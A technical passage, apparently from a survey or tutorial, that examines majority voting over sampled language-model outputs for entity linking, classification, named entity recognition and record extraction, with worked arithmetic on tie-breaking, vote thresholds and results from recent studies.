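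Published systems tend to break ties with whatever rule is easiest to program. Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, assign American billing codes to doctors' visits by rating each visit's complexity. They sort the tied answers and take the first, so the votes 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 give 2. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) merges labels from eleven different models and breaks ties by dictionary order.

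Each rule breaks a given tie the same way every time, but neither is neutral. If higher numbers mean more complex visits, the billing rule always breaks ties toward the simpler rating. Nassar's team note that systematic undercoding loses revenue and overcoding creates legal risk, so a clinic might want that bias, but it should choose it deliberately. Dictionary order is worse for opinion research, because with the labels "against", "favor" and "none", every tie involving "against" would count as opposition.

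A random draw breaks a tie without favouring any label, and storing the random seed makes the draw repeatable. Another way is to use the greedy answer if it is among the tied leaders, which gives the same output as not voting. Drawing more samples until one label leads also works, but it uses the most computation on inputs where the model gives the leading labels similar probabilities. When a wrong label would have serious consequences, a tie is a good reason to abstain.

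### Allowing "none of these"

A system without a "none" option has to return a wrong entry whenever the right one is missing from the list. Even when models have the option, they fail to choose it in many of these cases. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave language models 16 candidates per mention and told them to answer "None of the candidates" if nothing clearly matched. Each model answered once, at a temperature near zero, on nine test sets drawn from news, web pages and social media.

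In one set of runs, BM25, a standard search method that ranks entries by the words they share with the query, supplied the candidates. The right entity was missing from the candidates for 9.6% of mentions. GPT-5.4-mini detected 45% of these cases on average by answering "none", and 75% of its "none" answers were correct. The highest detection rate across the six models and three search methods was 56%.

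The way a benchmark scores "none" affects how useful the option looks. Under the usual measure, which counts every abstention as an error, GPT-5.4-mini with BM25 scored 86.3%. When Polat and colleagues gave credit for correct abstentions, the same answers scored 90.7%.

*It's All About the Confidence* (2026) found that, on historical documents, asking a model whether any candidate matches before asking which one caught more entities whose correct entry was missing from the list. A model that sees the question and the list together tends to pick something. On a collection where missing entries were rare, the separate question produced too many false alarms, and the single prompt did better. A labelled sample therefore helps in choosing a prompt, because it can be used to estimate how often the right entry will be missing.

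### Ten votes per mention: LELA

Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *LELA*, tested voting as part of an entity-linking system that needs no training on the database it uses.

LELA first runs a search that returns a long list of candidates, usually 64. A second model, the reranker, then reads the text with one candidate at a time and judges whether they match. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the tokens "yes" and "no", the candidate's score is

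$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

LELA gives a language model a numbered list of the ten highest-scoring candidates, with descriptions. The model reasons about them and returns a number. LELA samples ten such answers and takes the most common one.

The main test was ZESHEL, a benchmark of 10,000 mentions from fan-written encyclopedias about the Forgotten Realms, Lego, Star Trek and Yu-Gi-Oh. The benchmark supplies the 64 candidate entries for each mention. Its usual measure, normalised accuracy, counts only mentions whose correct entry is among those candidates. The table gives the average over the four subjects, in percent, for three language models.

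| Version of LELA | Magistral-Small-2509 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, ten samples | 83.11 | 76.79 | 68.00 |
| One sample | 76.48 | 71.03 | 63.51 |
| No reranker | 83.10 | 72.35 | 62.09 |
| No entity descriptions | 72.89 | 65.13 | 58.42 |
| No written reasoning | not tested | 54.23 | 40.14 |

The best result is slightly above the 82.75% of the strongest earlier system, which was trained on mentions from related encyclopedias, and far above the 51.08% of OneNet, an earlier system that also relied on prompting. Voting adds between 4.5 and 6.6 points, which is a lot for models released in 2025. But descriptions and reasoning help more, so a practitioner should add those before sampling ten answers. The comparison may also slightly overstate the gain from voting, because the baseline was one sampled answer instead of the greedy one.

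Accuracy levelled off at three samples for all the models, so ten were more than the system needed. The largest improvement came with the second sample.

### Why a second sample helped

The improvement at two samples is odd, because two votes cannot outvote anything. If both samples are valid and agree, the second changes nothing. If they disagree, they tie. Suppose each sample is right with probability $a$ and ties are broken at random. Both samples are right with probability $a^2$, and exactly one is right with probability $2a(1-a)$, in which case the system returns the right answer half the time. The total is

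$$a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2a(1-a) = a$$

Two valid votes are therefore as accurate as one. If some samples are invalid, a second sample helps because a valid second answer can replace an invalid first one. If a share $v$ of samples is invalid, a vote over two samples is right with probability $a(1+v)$. With many samples, this probability approaches $a/(1-v)$, even if the vote never corrects a wrong choice.

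For Magistral, an invalid rate of 8% would explain the whole difference between 76.48% and 83.11%. The formula would then give 82.6% at two samples and 83.1% at three, which fits the pattern of one large gain followed by a plateau. Invalid rates of about 7% would explain the differences for the two Qwen models. Haffoudhi and colleagues also found that the share of invalid outputs fell sharply at two samples.

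The experiment did not directly measure how much of the gain came from replacing invalid outputs. The conclusion that much of it did is inferred from these figures and assumes independent samples and random tie-breaking. Breaking ties in favor of the candidate that the reranker placed higher could also have contributed to the gain.

Haffoudhi and colleagues argue that the vote does more than repair invalid outputs, and they measured how much the sampled answers varied. All ten samples chose the same candidate for about 60% of mentions. They were split between two candidates for about 25% and among three for less than 10%. Voting could therefore affect which candidate was selected for a sizeable minority of mentions. These figures do not establish how often voting gave a better answer than a single valid sample would have. Measuring that requires counting repaired outputs and corrected choices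 separately.

If most of the benefit comes from repairing invalid answers, a program can query the model again only when an answer is invalid. At an invalid rate of 8%, that takes an average of 1.09 calls per mention instead of ten. With Magistral, the full system took 44 seconds per mention on ZESHEL, and each sample used about 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

Training can also be a better use of computation than voting. Haffoudhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correct reasoning that a larger model had produced for Wikipedia mentions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ZESHEL rose from 68.00% to 78.61%, more than twice its gain from voting.

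### When the right entry is not on the list

The ZESHEL accuracies count only the 68% of mentions for which LELA's first search found the right entry. If the model then chooses correctly 83% of the time, the whole system is right on about 56% of all mentions, and voting cannot raise that above 68%.

The reranker can also lose correct entries. When it cut the list from 64 entries to 10 on the Forgotten Realms part of ZESHEL, it kept 98% of the correct entries that the search had found. On scientific acronyms, where many candidates differ only in technical details, it kept 63%. The language model then chose correctly in 74% of the remaining cases, for an overall accuracy of about 47%.

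A longer list loses fewer entries but makes the choice harder. In one example, a text says that a desert people revered several gods, "especially Maztica". With all 64 candidates in the prompt, the model chose the continent of Maztica, the first entry on the list. With ten, it chose the goddess of the same name, who was seventh. Overall accuracy was highest with around ten candidates for all the models.

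The quality of the other candidates also matters. In the tests by Polat and colleagues, Wikipedia's own search included the right entity among 16 candidates more often than BM25 did (93.3% against 90.4%), but GPT-5.4-mini scored lower with the Wikipedia candidates (82.2% against 86.3%). This is probably because BM25 searched a cleaner list, while Wikipedia often returned vague matches and disambiguation pages.

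Sometimes the database has no correct entry for a mention. In a benchmark based on ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations, 813 of 1,824 mentions have no matching entry. One job advertisement is for someone to "develop tools" for internal teams. The candidate entries included business process modelling and software frameworks, and the model correctly answered that none applied.

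That success was unusual for LELA's default model, Magistral. The table gives LELA's accuracy in percent, with ten votes per mention. Dense retrieval searches by comparing embeddings instead of words.

| Model and search method | Mentions with no right entry | Mentions with a right entry | All mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral, dense retrieval | 5.4 | 43.9 | 26.8 |
| Magistral, BM25 | 7.3 | 41.4 | 26.2 |
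| Qwen3-30B-A3B, dense retrieval | 28.0 | 43.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BM25 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.4 |
| Always answering "none" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |

Magistral was the best of the three models on ZESHEL, but on ESCO it almost never identified missing entries. Changing the model helped far more than ten votes did. Dense retrieval found 95.6% of the entries that existed, compared with 80.8% for BM25, but it made missing entries harder to identify, probably because it supplied more plausible wrong candidates for mentions that had no entry.

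Voting can make this problem worse. Suppose a model answers "none" in 30% of samples and picks the same wrong entry in the other 70%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but with ten samples and random tie-breaking, "none" wins only about 10% of the time. LELA's one-sample test covered only ZESHEL, so we don't know whether voting had this effect on ESCO. A system that must catch missing entries could accept "none" with fewer votes than it requires for an entry, though this would cause more false alarms.

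### The order of the candidates

A model may favour a candidate because of its position in the list. Haffoudhi and colleagues compared several candidate orders on ZESHEL and obtained the following accuracies, in percent. These are averages over mentions, so they differ slightly from the earlier averages over subjects.

| Order of the ten candidates | Magistral-Small-2509 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-4B |
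|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker's order | 81.88 | 74.42 | 65.84 |
| BM25 order | 81.26 | 74.34 | 63.72 |
| Random | 81.56 | 72.92 | 61.00 |
| Right answer moved to first place | 81.91 | 75.43 | 65.20 |

The order of the candidates hardly affected Magistral, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly five points when the order was random. The position of "none" made little difference on ESCO. With Magistral, moving it from first to last reduced recognition of missing entries from 5.4% to 3.9%, which is within the margin of error.

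Noullet and colleagues found larger effects in models of seven or eight billion parameters. When they shuffled the candidates ten times for the same news articles, F1 ranged from 59.6% to 73.0% for Llama 3, from 57.6% to 72.8% for Qwen and from 32.5% to 43.7% for Mistral. These runs took the candidate the model gave the highest probability, which seems to exaggerate the effect. With the system's normal decoding, two Mistral runs with different candidate orders differed by 3.7 points on average across five datasets.

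Their remedy gives every candidate in the list the same position numbers and stops the model from relating one candidate to another while it reads them. The result is then identical whatever order the candidates are in, but average accuracy barely changed. The method requires a model whose internal workings the user can modify.

Voting does not remove this bias if the list is in the same order for every sample, because all the samples are then biased towards the same position. A program can instead shuffle the list for each sample and translate the numbers back, as Chejarla did. This makes sense for class labels, which usually have no natural order. For entity linking with a small model, the figures for Qwen3-4B suggest keeping the reranker's order, because it gives the model information about which candidates are more likely.

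### Results in classification

Stance detection was an early test of voting on class labels. The task is to decide whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a target such as a politician or a policy. *Stance Reasoner* (Taranukhin, Shwartz and Milios, 2024) gave LLaMA 65B, an open model from 2023, six worked examples and asked it to reason about tweets before choosing a label. A vote over five samples at a temperature of 0.7 raised F1 from 70.6% to 72.6%. With less varied examples, the vote raised F1 from 66.9% to 68.4%. Without voting, the more varied examples raised F1 by 3.7 points, nearly twice the 2-point gain from adding the vote to them, and required no extra calls.

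The vote shares could also point to mislabelled or ambiguous tweets. All five samples labelled one tweet as supporting concern about climate change, although the dataset listed it as neutral. The tweet praised Urgenda, an environmental group that the annotators had apparently not recognised. Taranukhin and colleagues found 88 annotation errors in total by reading tweets alongside the model's reasoning. Ambiguous tweets tended to have low vote shares, such as 0.4.

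More recent models have gained less from voting. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 radiology questions, each with four or five options, and compared each model's greedy answers with votes over its samples. Each vote used 20 samples, except for two DeepSeek models, which had five and three. The models answered from memory, with passages retrieved from a radiology reference site, or with an explanation that supported the right answer but included one distracting sentence. The figures are percentages averaged over the eight models.

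| Condition | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, greedy | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 79.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 94.5 | 94.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 80.8 | 81.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |

High-risk errors are wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement. The largest gain in accuracy was 0.7 points, which is close to zero: between one and two questions out of 200. Voting could change few answers because the samples rarely disagreed. On a stability scale where 100% means every sample gives the same answer, the averages ranged from 94.6% to 99.2%.

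Better evidence had a much larger effect. Across 34 models, a short explanation by a radiologist raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1%. The radiologist knew the right answers, so this is an upper limit on what retrieval could achieve, but it suggests improving the evidence first. Voting among three different models did not help much either, and on average was slightly less accurate than the best of the three.

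Voting can also lower accuracy on many questions when a task is too hard for the model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. The drop in total accuracy can be much smaller, because voting can raise accuracy on the remaining questions. For example, if voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 20% to zero on six questions in ten and raises it from 70% to 100% on the other four, total accuracy does not change. Using agreement to decide how many samples each question needed changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

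### Text annotation and billing codes

Researchers who label texts with language models often combine several answers by voting to make the labels more reliable, meaning that repeating the procedure would give similar results. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) took votes over the answers to differently worded prompts with the same meaning. For GPT-4o mini on a question-classification task, a measure of agreement between prompts rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five. The paper warns that voting may not make the labels more correct.

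*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Voting across several models raised agreement with individual people by 0.07 on average. Combining the human labels by majority had a similar effect (0.08). Some of the gain from voting may therefore come from removing unusual judgements, although a minority reading of a text can be defensible, according to the study.

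In medical billing, Nassar and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each visit's problems, data and risk. They took a vote on each rating, then used fixed rules to turn the ratings into a code. Compared with a single run, three votes improved the accuracy of the final code by 1.2% in relative terms, and five improved it by 3.1%. The data rating improved most, by 19.9% with five votes, while the problem rating was best with three and then declined slightly.

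The test set had only 99 visits, so a gain of 1.2% is about one visit. The correct codes are uncertain too, since the team's expert disagreed with professional coders on 56% of the visits used for development. At temperature zero the runs could hardly differ, and the team used the vote mainly to make results repeatable. The team chose three runs, which tripled the cost, because five more than quadrupled it.

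Counting several labels from each sample may help more than drawing extra samples. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) had each sample list every label it found plausible and gave each listed label one vote. If three of five samples put label A first and two put label B first, A wins an ordinary vote. But if the three that put A first also list B, and the other two list only B, then B wins by five votes to three. The right label can therefore win even when it is not the model's most common first choice. On two sets of questions and banking queries, this method was more accurate than voting on single labels, and most of the additional improvement came by the fifth sample.

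## Voting item by item: entities, relations and extracted records

Many extraction tasks require a list of unknown length, such as every person named in an article or every material tested in a paper. Voting on whole lists usually fails, because two lists that differ in a single item count as different answers. A program can count votes for each item instead, but this requires a rule for how many votes an item must get to be kept.

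### Why two lists rarely match

Suppose a document contains ten facts and a model finds each one in 90% of samples, independently of the others. Two samples agree on a given fact, by both including it or both omitting it, with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. They give identical lists with probability $0.82^{10}$, or about 0.14. With twenty facts, the probability falls to about 0.02, and invented items lower it further.

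Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq (2025), in *ReWiSe*, give the example of a question asking which countries border the United States. Four samples answer "Canada, Mexico", "Mexico", "Canada" and "Canada, Panama". No list appears twice, so a vote over lists ends in a four-way tie. But Canada appears in three samples, Mexico in two and Panama in one. A program that keeps every country named in at least half the samples returns the correct answer, Canada and Mexico.

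### Counting votes for items

Item-level voting pools everything the samples returned and counts how many samples contain each item. If $S_i$ is the set of items in sample $i$, an item $x$ gets

$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x \in S_i]$$

votes, and the program keeps every item with at least $k$ votes. A sample gives an item only one vote, even if it lists the item twice. Unlike a plurality vote, this procedure can return several winners or none. If the samples have too little in common, the result is an empty list, which works as an abstention.

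The program also needs a rule for which details must match for two items to count as the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) identifies an entity by its text, label and occurrence number, so a second mention of the same crop stays separate from the first. It identifies a relation by those three details for each of the two entities, plus the relation type. A difference in any of the seven details splits the vote. If samples agree on each entity and on the relation type 90% of the time, independently, the complete relation appears in about 73% of them. Records with many fields have the same problem. Voting on each field separately preserves more votes but can combine values from different records.

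*Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) was an early paper to use the method. The task was to find each aspect of a product or service that a review mentions and the reviewer's opinion of it. With 15 samples at a temperature of 0.8, thresholds between 7 and 12 worked well.

### What a threshold keeps and removes

If an item appears in each sample with probability $q$, its chance of surviving the vote is

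$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

The table gives this chance for three items, using eight samples.

| Votes needed | True item, in 40% of samples | False item, in 20% of samples | Fabrication, in 80% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.17 |

Suppose a document has ten true items of the first kind and ten false items of the second. A single sample returns four true items and two false ones on average, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 40%. With a threshold of three, the vote returns about 6.8 true items and 2.0 false ones, so precision rises to 77% and recall to 68%. With a threshold of five, it returns 1.7 true items and 0.1 false ones, so precision is 94% but recall is only 17%, less than half that of a single sample.

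As the number of samples grows, the vote keeps nearly every item whose probability is above the threshold fraction and drops nearly every item below it, but the threshold does not change. Any threshold high enough to remove the fabrication in the last column will almost certainly remove the true item as well.

### Records from materials papers

Khalighinejad and colleagues were among the first to test item-level voting on long documents. The model had to extract records from polymer nanocomposite papers, each consisting of a polymer, a filler and the amount of filler. A paper had six records on average and as many as 50. GPT-4 Turbo produced eight outputs per paper at a temperature of 0.7, and a program kept the records that appeared in at least three of them. The baseline was one output at temperature zero. Strict scoring requires the whole record to be right, while partial scoring gives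 credit for each correct part. The figures are percentages for 141 test papers.

| Measure | One answer | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
| Strict precision | 44.8 | 51.6 |
| Strict recall | 30.2 | 31.1 |
| Strict F1 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Partial precision | 64.9 | 73.5 |
| Partial recall | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Partial F1 | 52.3 | 54.9 |

The gain was almost entirely in precision. Even so, nearly half of the records that survived the vote were wrong under strict scoring.

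Using a search program to cut each paper down to its most relevant passages was cheaper than voting and did about as well on partial scoring. A single answer from GPT-4 Turbo on the shortened papers had a partial F1 of 54.8%. Its precision of 64.5% was lower than the vote's, but its recall of 47.7% was higher. Its strict F1 was 36.9%, between the other two.

Khalighinejad and colleagues chose the number of outputs and the threshold by trying eleven combinations on 52 other papers. With a threshold of three, F1 was 39.7% for seven outputs, 43.4% for eight and 41.8% for nine. One extra output is unlikely to make that much difference, so the choice of eight was probably partly due to chance.

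### Why tuning for F1 can favour a low threshold

A threshold of three out of eight keeps records that most of the outputs left out. This can be the best choice for F1 because of how the measure works. If a program returns $R$ items, of which $C$ are correct, and the reference list has $G$ items, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{R + G}$$

An item with probability $p$ of being correct adds an average of $2p$ to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. Including it therefore raises F1 on average if $p$ exceeds $C/(R+G)$, which is half the current F1.

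At a strict F1 of 38.8%, adding a record raises the expected score if the record has more than a 19.4% chance of being correct, so even one that is four times as likely to be wrong as right would help slightly. Tuning for F1 on a difficult task can therefore produce a threshold low enough to admit many fabrications. Someone who wants fewer invented records can decide what precision they need, then use labelled examples to find the lowest threshold that achieves it.

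### Named entities: the span, then the type

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or organisation. A sampled answer can include the right name but give it the wrong type. Suppose we sample five answers for a sentence that mentions Tianjin. Two label it a geopolitical entity, one labels it a location and two omit it. If the program counts votes for name and type together, no answer has a majority, so it drops Tianjin even though three of the five samples included it.

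Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, avoided this by voting in two stages:

1. Keep each span that appears in more than half of the samples, whatever its type.
2. Give each remaining span the type that most often accompanies it.

Tianjin passes the first stage with three votes, and "geopolitical entity" wins the second by two votes to one. Only two of the five samples gave this final answer, so a program that stores vote shares should store one for the span and another for the type.

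Two-stage voting still splits votes when samples disagree about where a name begins or ends. One of Xie and colleagues' examples contains "German athlete Bao Lizzo", but the correct span is only the name. A system can merge spans by word overlap or vote on each token separately. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* (2025) votes on each token across three runs and leaves tied tokens untagged. If one run marks the whole phrase and two mark only the name, "German" and "athlete" get one vote each and are left untagged.

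In 2023, Xie and colleagues tested the two-stage vote on GPT-3.5, with five samples at temperature 0.7 and a baseline at temperature zero. They prompted the model either for all entity types at once or for one type at a time in a continuing dialogue. In the dialogue, the program could vote after each question and add the winning answer to the conversation, or run the whole dialogue five times and vote at the end. The table gives F1 in percent. The two power-plant datasets consist of Chinese technical reports, OntoNotes 4 is also Chinese, and ACE05 is English.

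| Dataset | All types, one answer | All types, vote | One type at a time, one answer | Vote after each question | Vote after the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPlantFlat | 27.85 | 28.85 | 36.57 | 33.46 | 26.98 |
| PowerPlantNested | 20.43 | 20.72 | 30.14 | 32.15 | 31.92 |
| OntoNotes 4 | 35.16 | 35.79 | 38.79 | 39.57 | 39.15 |
| ACE05 | 29.45 | 29.37 | 35.57 | 31.98 | 34.38 |

Voting changed the score by one point or less with the simpler prompt. With the dialogue, it raised the score on two datasets and lowered it on the other two, in one case by almost ten points. Asking about one type at a time raised the score by 3.6 to 9.7 points before any voting.

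The errors on OntoNotes 4 show more clearly what voting can filter out. Xie and colleagues compared the dialogue alone with a version that added voting and grammatical information about each sentence. Predicted names that were not in the text fell from 36 to 10, and predictions that overlapped no real entity fell from 220 to 176. Missed entities rose slightly, from 41 to 43, and type errors rose from 150 to 156. The grammatical information may account for some of these changes. A simple text search would also have caught every name that was not in the text.

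In *Self-Improving for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition with Large Language Models* (2023), the same researchers used votes differently, to choose worked examples for later prompts. GPT-3.5 labelled 500 sentences five times each, and the most reliable labels became the examples. Most correct entities had high vote counts and most incorrect ones had low counts. With the best method of choosing examples by entity votes, a threshold of four votes gave an average F1 score of 57.8% on four datasets, compared with 57.5% for three votes, 56.6% for all five and 53.6% without examples.

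Two-stage voting did a little better, at 58.2%. Using the correct labels to remove every wrong entity from the examples raised the score to 63.1%, so there was still considerable room to improve on the vote. The approach also needed a capable model. With Llama 2 13B, adding examples chosen by vote cut F1 from 42% to 24% on one dataset and from 29% to 9% on another.

### Keeping one whole response

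Instead of building a new list, a program can return the single sample whose items have the most support. This guarantees that the items come from one coherent reading of the text. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *ReverseNER*, first count how many samples contain each entity, then score each sample by the average count of its entities:

$$\text{score}(S_i) = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{x \in S_i} v(x)$$

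The highest score wins. If more than half of the samples contain no entities, the program returns none.

Scoring each sampled list by the average number of votes for its items favours short lists. Suppose five samples extract entities from the sentence "Lily and Mark collaborate at the World Health Organization in Geneva". Three find all four entities, one misses Geneva, and one finds only Lily and Mark. Each person then has 5 votes, the organisation has 4 and the city has 3. The complete list scores 4.25, the list without Geneva scores 4.67, and the list with only the two people scores 5, so it is selected. Keeping every entity with at least three votes would have retained all four.

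The results on WikiGold, a set of labelled Wikipedia sentences, fit this bias. With GPT-4o mini and five samples, the method raised precision from 74.96% to 78.43% and lowered recall from 79.11% to 78.45%. Most of the benefit came from "miscellaneous", the vaguest entity type, for which precision rose from 47.86% to 55.53% and recall fell from 72.50% to 70.15%.

Wang, Mei and colleagues also compared their method with a plain vote over whole responses. That vote does better on single sentences than on long documents because the lists from single sentences are short. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

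| Dataset | Most common response | Best-supported response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiGold | 78.00 | 78.45 | +0.45 |
| CoNLL03 | 77.41 | 77.78 | +0.37 |
| GovAff | 83.34 | 83.53 | +0.19 |
| People's Daily | 77.72 | 75.62 | −2.10 |

The differences were under half a point except on People's Daily, where counting whole responses was 2.1 points better. That dataset has only three entity types, all clearly defined, so there was less to gain from dropping doubtful entities.

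### Stable labels with unstable evidence

*EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on annotations of messages between patients and their clinics. Each annotation had a broad code, a more specific sub-code and a short supporting quotation. Message excerpts had about six annotations on average.

The program kept every pair of code and sub-code that appeared in at least half the samples. For each pair, it then chose the quotation with the highest average word overlap with the other quotations. The table gives F1 in percent for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on this task, on 260 test excerpts.

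| Part of the annotation | Greedy answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 86.07 | 86.31 |
| Code and sub-code | 75.51 | 74.75 |
| Quotation | 82.85 | 69.96 |
| All three together | 60.57 | 53.61 |

The labels hardly changed, but the quotations got much worse. Fodeh and colleagues explain that a sampled answer can have the right label but quote the text less exactly. The quotations averaged four words, and the scoring required a word overlap of at least 0.6, so a four-word quotation missing two words failed.

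The voting rule probably made matters worse. It returned one quotation for each pair of labels, so if two passages in a message had the same labels, it dropped one. Grouping the quotations before choosing between them would avoid this.

Fodeh and colleagues also tried attaching the labels from the vote to the quotations from the greedy answer. This repaired the quotations, but the combined score was 60.41%, no better than the greedy answer alone. Averaging the weights of several separately trained copies of the model helped more, raising the score of a single greedy answer to 62.99%.

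### Voting only where the model is unsure

Voting on every input wastes calls on inputs the model already answers consistently. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) voted only on the half of their sentences whose entity labels the model had given the lowest probabilities.

They showed DeepSeek-V3 100 human-labelled sentences and had it label 2,000 more in each of five subjects, from politics to music. For each low-confidence sentence, they got two more answers from the model, with the worked examples in a different order, and chose the spans and types by a two-out-of-three vote. They then trained a small model on the resulting labels and measured its F1 on human-labelled test sentences.

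| Treatment of the low-confidence sentences | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.01 |
| Vote over three answers | 83.70 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 83.78 |
| Separate prompts for invented, missing and mistyped entities | 84.80 |

Voting helped in all five subjects, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The separate prompts gained more than twice as much on average, but needed three extra calls per sentence, while voting needed two. One of those prompts was used to find missing entities, which is not possible by voting. Because the scores come from the small model, they measure label quality only indirectly.

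### A threshold for each relation

Some relations have one answer and others have hundreds, so the same threshold may not suit them all. Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq developed ReWiSe for a 2025 competition in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to fill in facts from memory. They drew 20 samples per question, each with a different random set of five worked examples, and used validation data to choose a rule for each relation. For numbers, such as the area of an island, they took the median.

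The table compares one sample with the merged answer on the validation data, in percent. At a threshold of 50%, an item must appear in at least half of the samples.

| Relation | Rule | Precision, 1 sample | Precision, 20 | Recall, 1 sample | Recall, 20 | F1, 1 sample | F1, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that share a border | 50% | 63.9 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 62.8 | 90.5 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 30% | 20.0 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.8 | 18.9 | 56.4 |
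| City where a person died | Plurality | 7.5 | 79.0 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 7.7 | 45.0 |
| Winners of an award | 5% | 16.6 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| All six relations | | 20.4 | 53.2 | 40.2 | 44.9 | 19.7 | 41.5 |

These are the largest gains of any study here, but agreement may not explain all of them. A model that names one city per person should have equal precision and recall. The gap between 7.5% precision and 53.0% recall suggests that the scoring gave full recall for people with no recorded city of death, even when the answer was wrong. The vote could return "none", so part of the improvement probably came from handling empty answers better. The same may be true of companies that are not listed on any exchange.

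The chosen thresholds are close to the break-even points for F1, which are half the final F1. The thresholds were 50% for borders, 30% for stock exchanges and 5% for awards, while the break-even points were 45%, 28% and 2%. The comparison is rough because a vote share is not the same as the probability of being correct, and because the competition averaged F1 over questions.

For awards, the threshold was deliberately set at 5% of the 20 samples, which is one sample, so the program kept every name that appeared in any of them. Some awards had more than 200 winners, so the worked examples taught the model to list one group at a time, such as everyone who won the Fields Medal in 1990. Two correct samples could then have no names in common, so agreement was useless for judging whether a name was correct.

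Pooling did not solve the problem. On the test data, ReWiSe had higher recall for awards than the competition's baseline, which took one answer without written reasoning (19.3% against 9.0%), but lower precision (5.4% against 24.0%) and lower F1 (8.3% against 11.7%). Awards were the only relation on which ReWiSe did worse than the baseline. Over all six relations, it scored 44.4% against the baseline's 21.2% and won the competition.

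### Items that the samples miss

Voting tends to improve precision more than recall because a model can usually be wrong in more ways than it can be right. Invented items often differ from sample to sample, so each gets few votes. True items that the model finds easily are already in the greedy answer, so voting adds little there. Voting also cannot recover an item that appears in none of the samples, whatever the threshold.

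Voting may discard even true items that the model finds, if it finds them too rarely. A true item that appears in 5% of samples has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples, but only a 0.6% chance of appearing in at least three. Lowering the threshold from three votes to one would keep the item whenever it appeared, but would also keep every fabricated item that appeared even once.

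A second check can make such a low threshold safer. *EL4NER* (2025) combines the candidate spans from several small models, then has the models vote only on each span's type. Fodeh and colleagues tried something similar with one model. When an answer had fewer than four annotations, they drew more samples and added any new annotation whose quotation occurred word for word in the message, a check that doesn't catch wrong labels. The combined score fell slightly, from 60.57% to 59.40%.

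Sometimes the information is missing from the model's input. GPT-4 Turbo missed 773 of the 1,052 records in the nanocomposite papers. Some of the missed records came from graphs, which a text-only model cannot read however many times it is sampled. For records that are in the text, a different prompt can help. When Khalighinejad and colleagues had the model list the materials first and then judge each possible combination, strict recall rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, but precision fell from 44.8% to 28.4%.

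Stored samples can help a practitioner decide what to change. If the samples together contain most of the reference items but the vote drops many of them, a lower voting threshold or a second check may help. If the samples lack the reference items, the system needs better input, a different prompt or a stronger model.

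## Merged outputs that no sample gave: records, graphs and rankings

Item-level voting decides each item separately. This is reasonable for a list of names, but the fields of a record and the links of a graph depend on one another, so voting on the parts can produce a whole that no sample contained. Sometimes every sample contains mistakes and the vote corrects them. At other times merging produces a fabricated output, even though every part won its vote.

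### A record made from three others

Suppose three samples each extract one record from a paper on polymer nanocomposites. Each record gives the matrix (the polymer), the filler and the loading (the amount of filler).

| | Matrix | Filler | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | polystyrene | silica | 1% |
| Sample 2 | polystyrene | alumina | 5% |
| Sample 3 | epoxy | silica | 5% |
| Vote on each field | polystyrene | silica | 5% |

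Each winning value has two votes out of three, but no sample contains polystyrene with 5% silica. Checking the values in pairs would not expose the problem, because every pair in the merged record occurs in one of the samples.

The merged record could still be correct, but the same votes can also produce a false one. If the paper describes a single material and each sample misread a different field, voting corrects all three errors. If the paper describes three materials and each sample correctly reported a different one, voting combines three true records into a false one.

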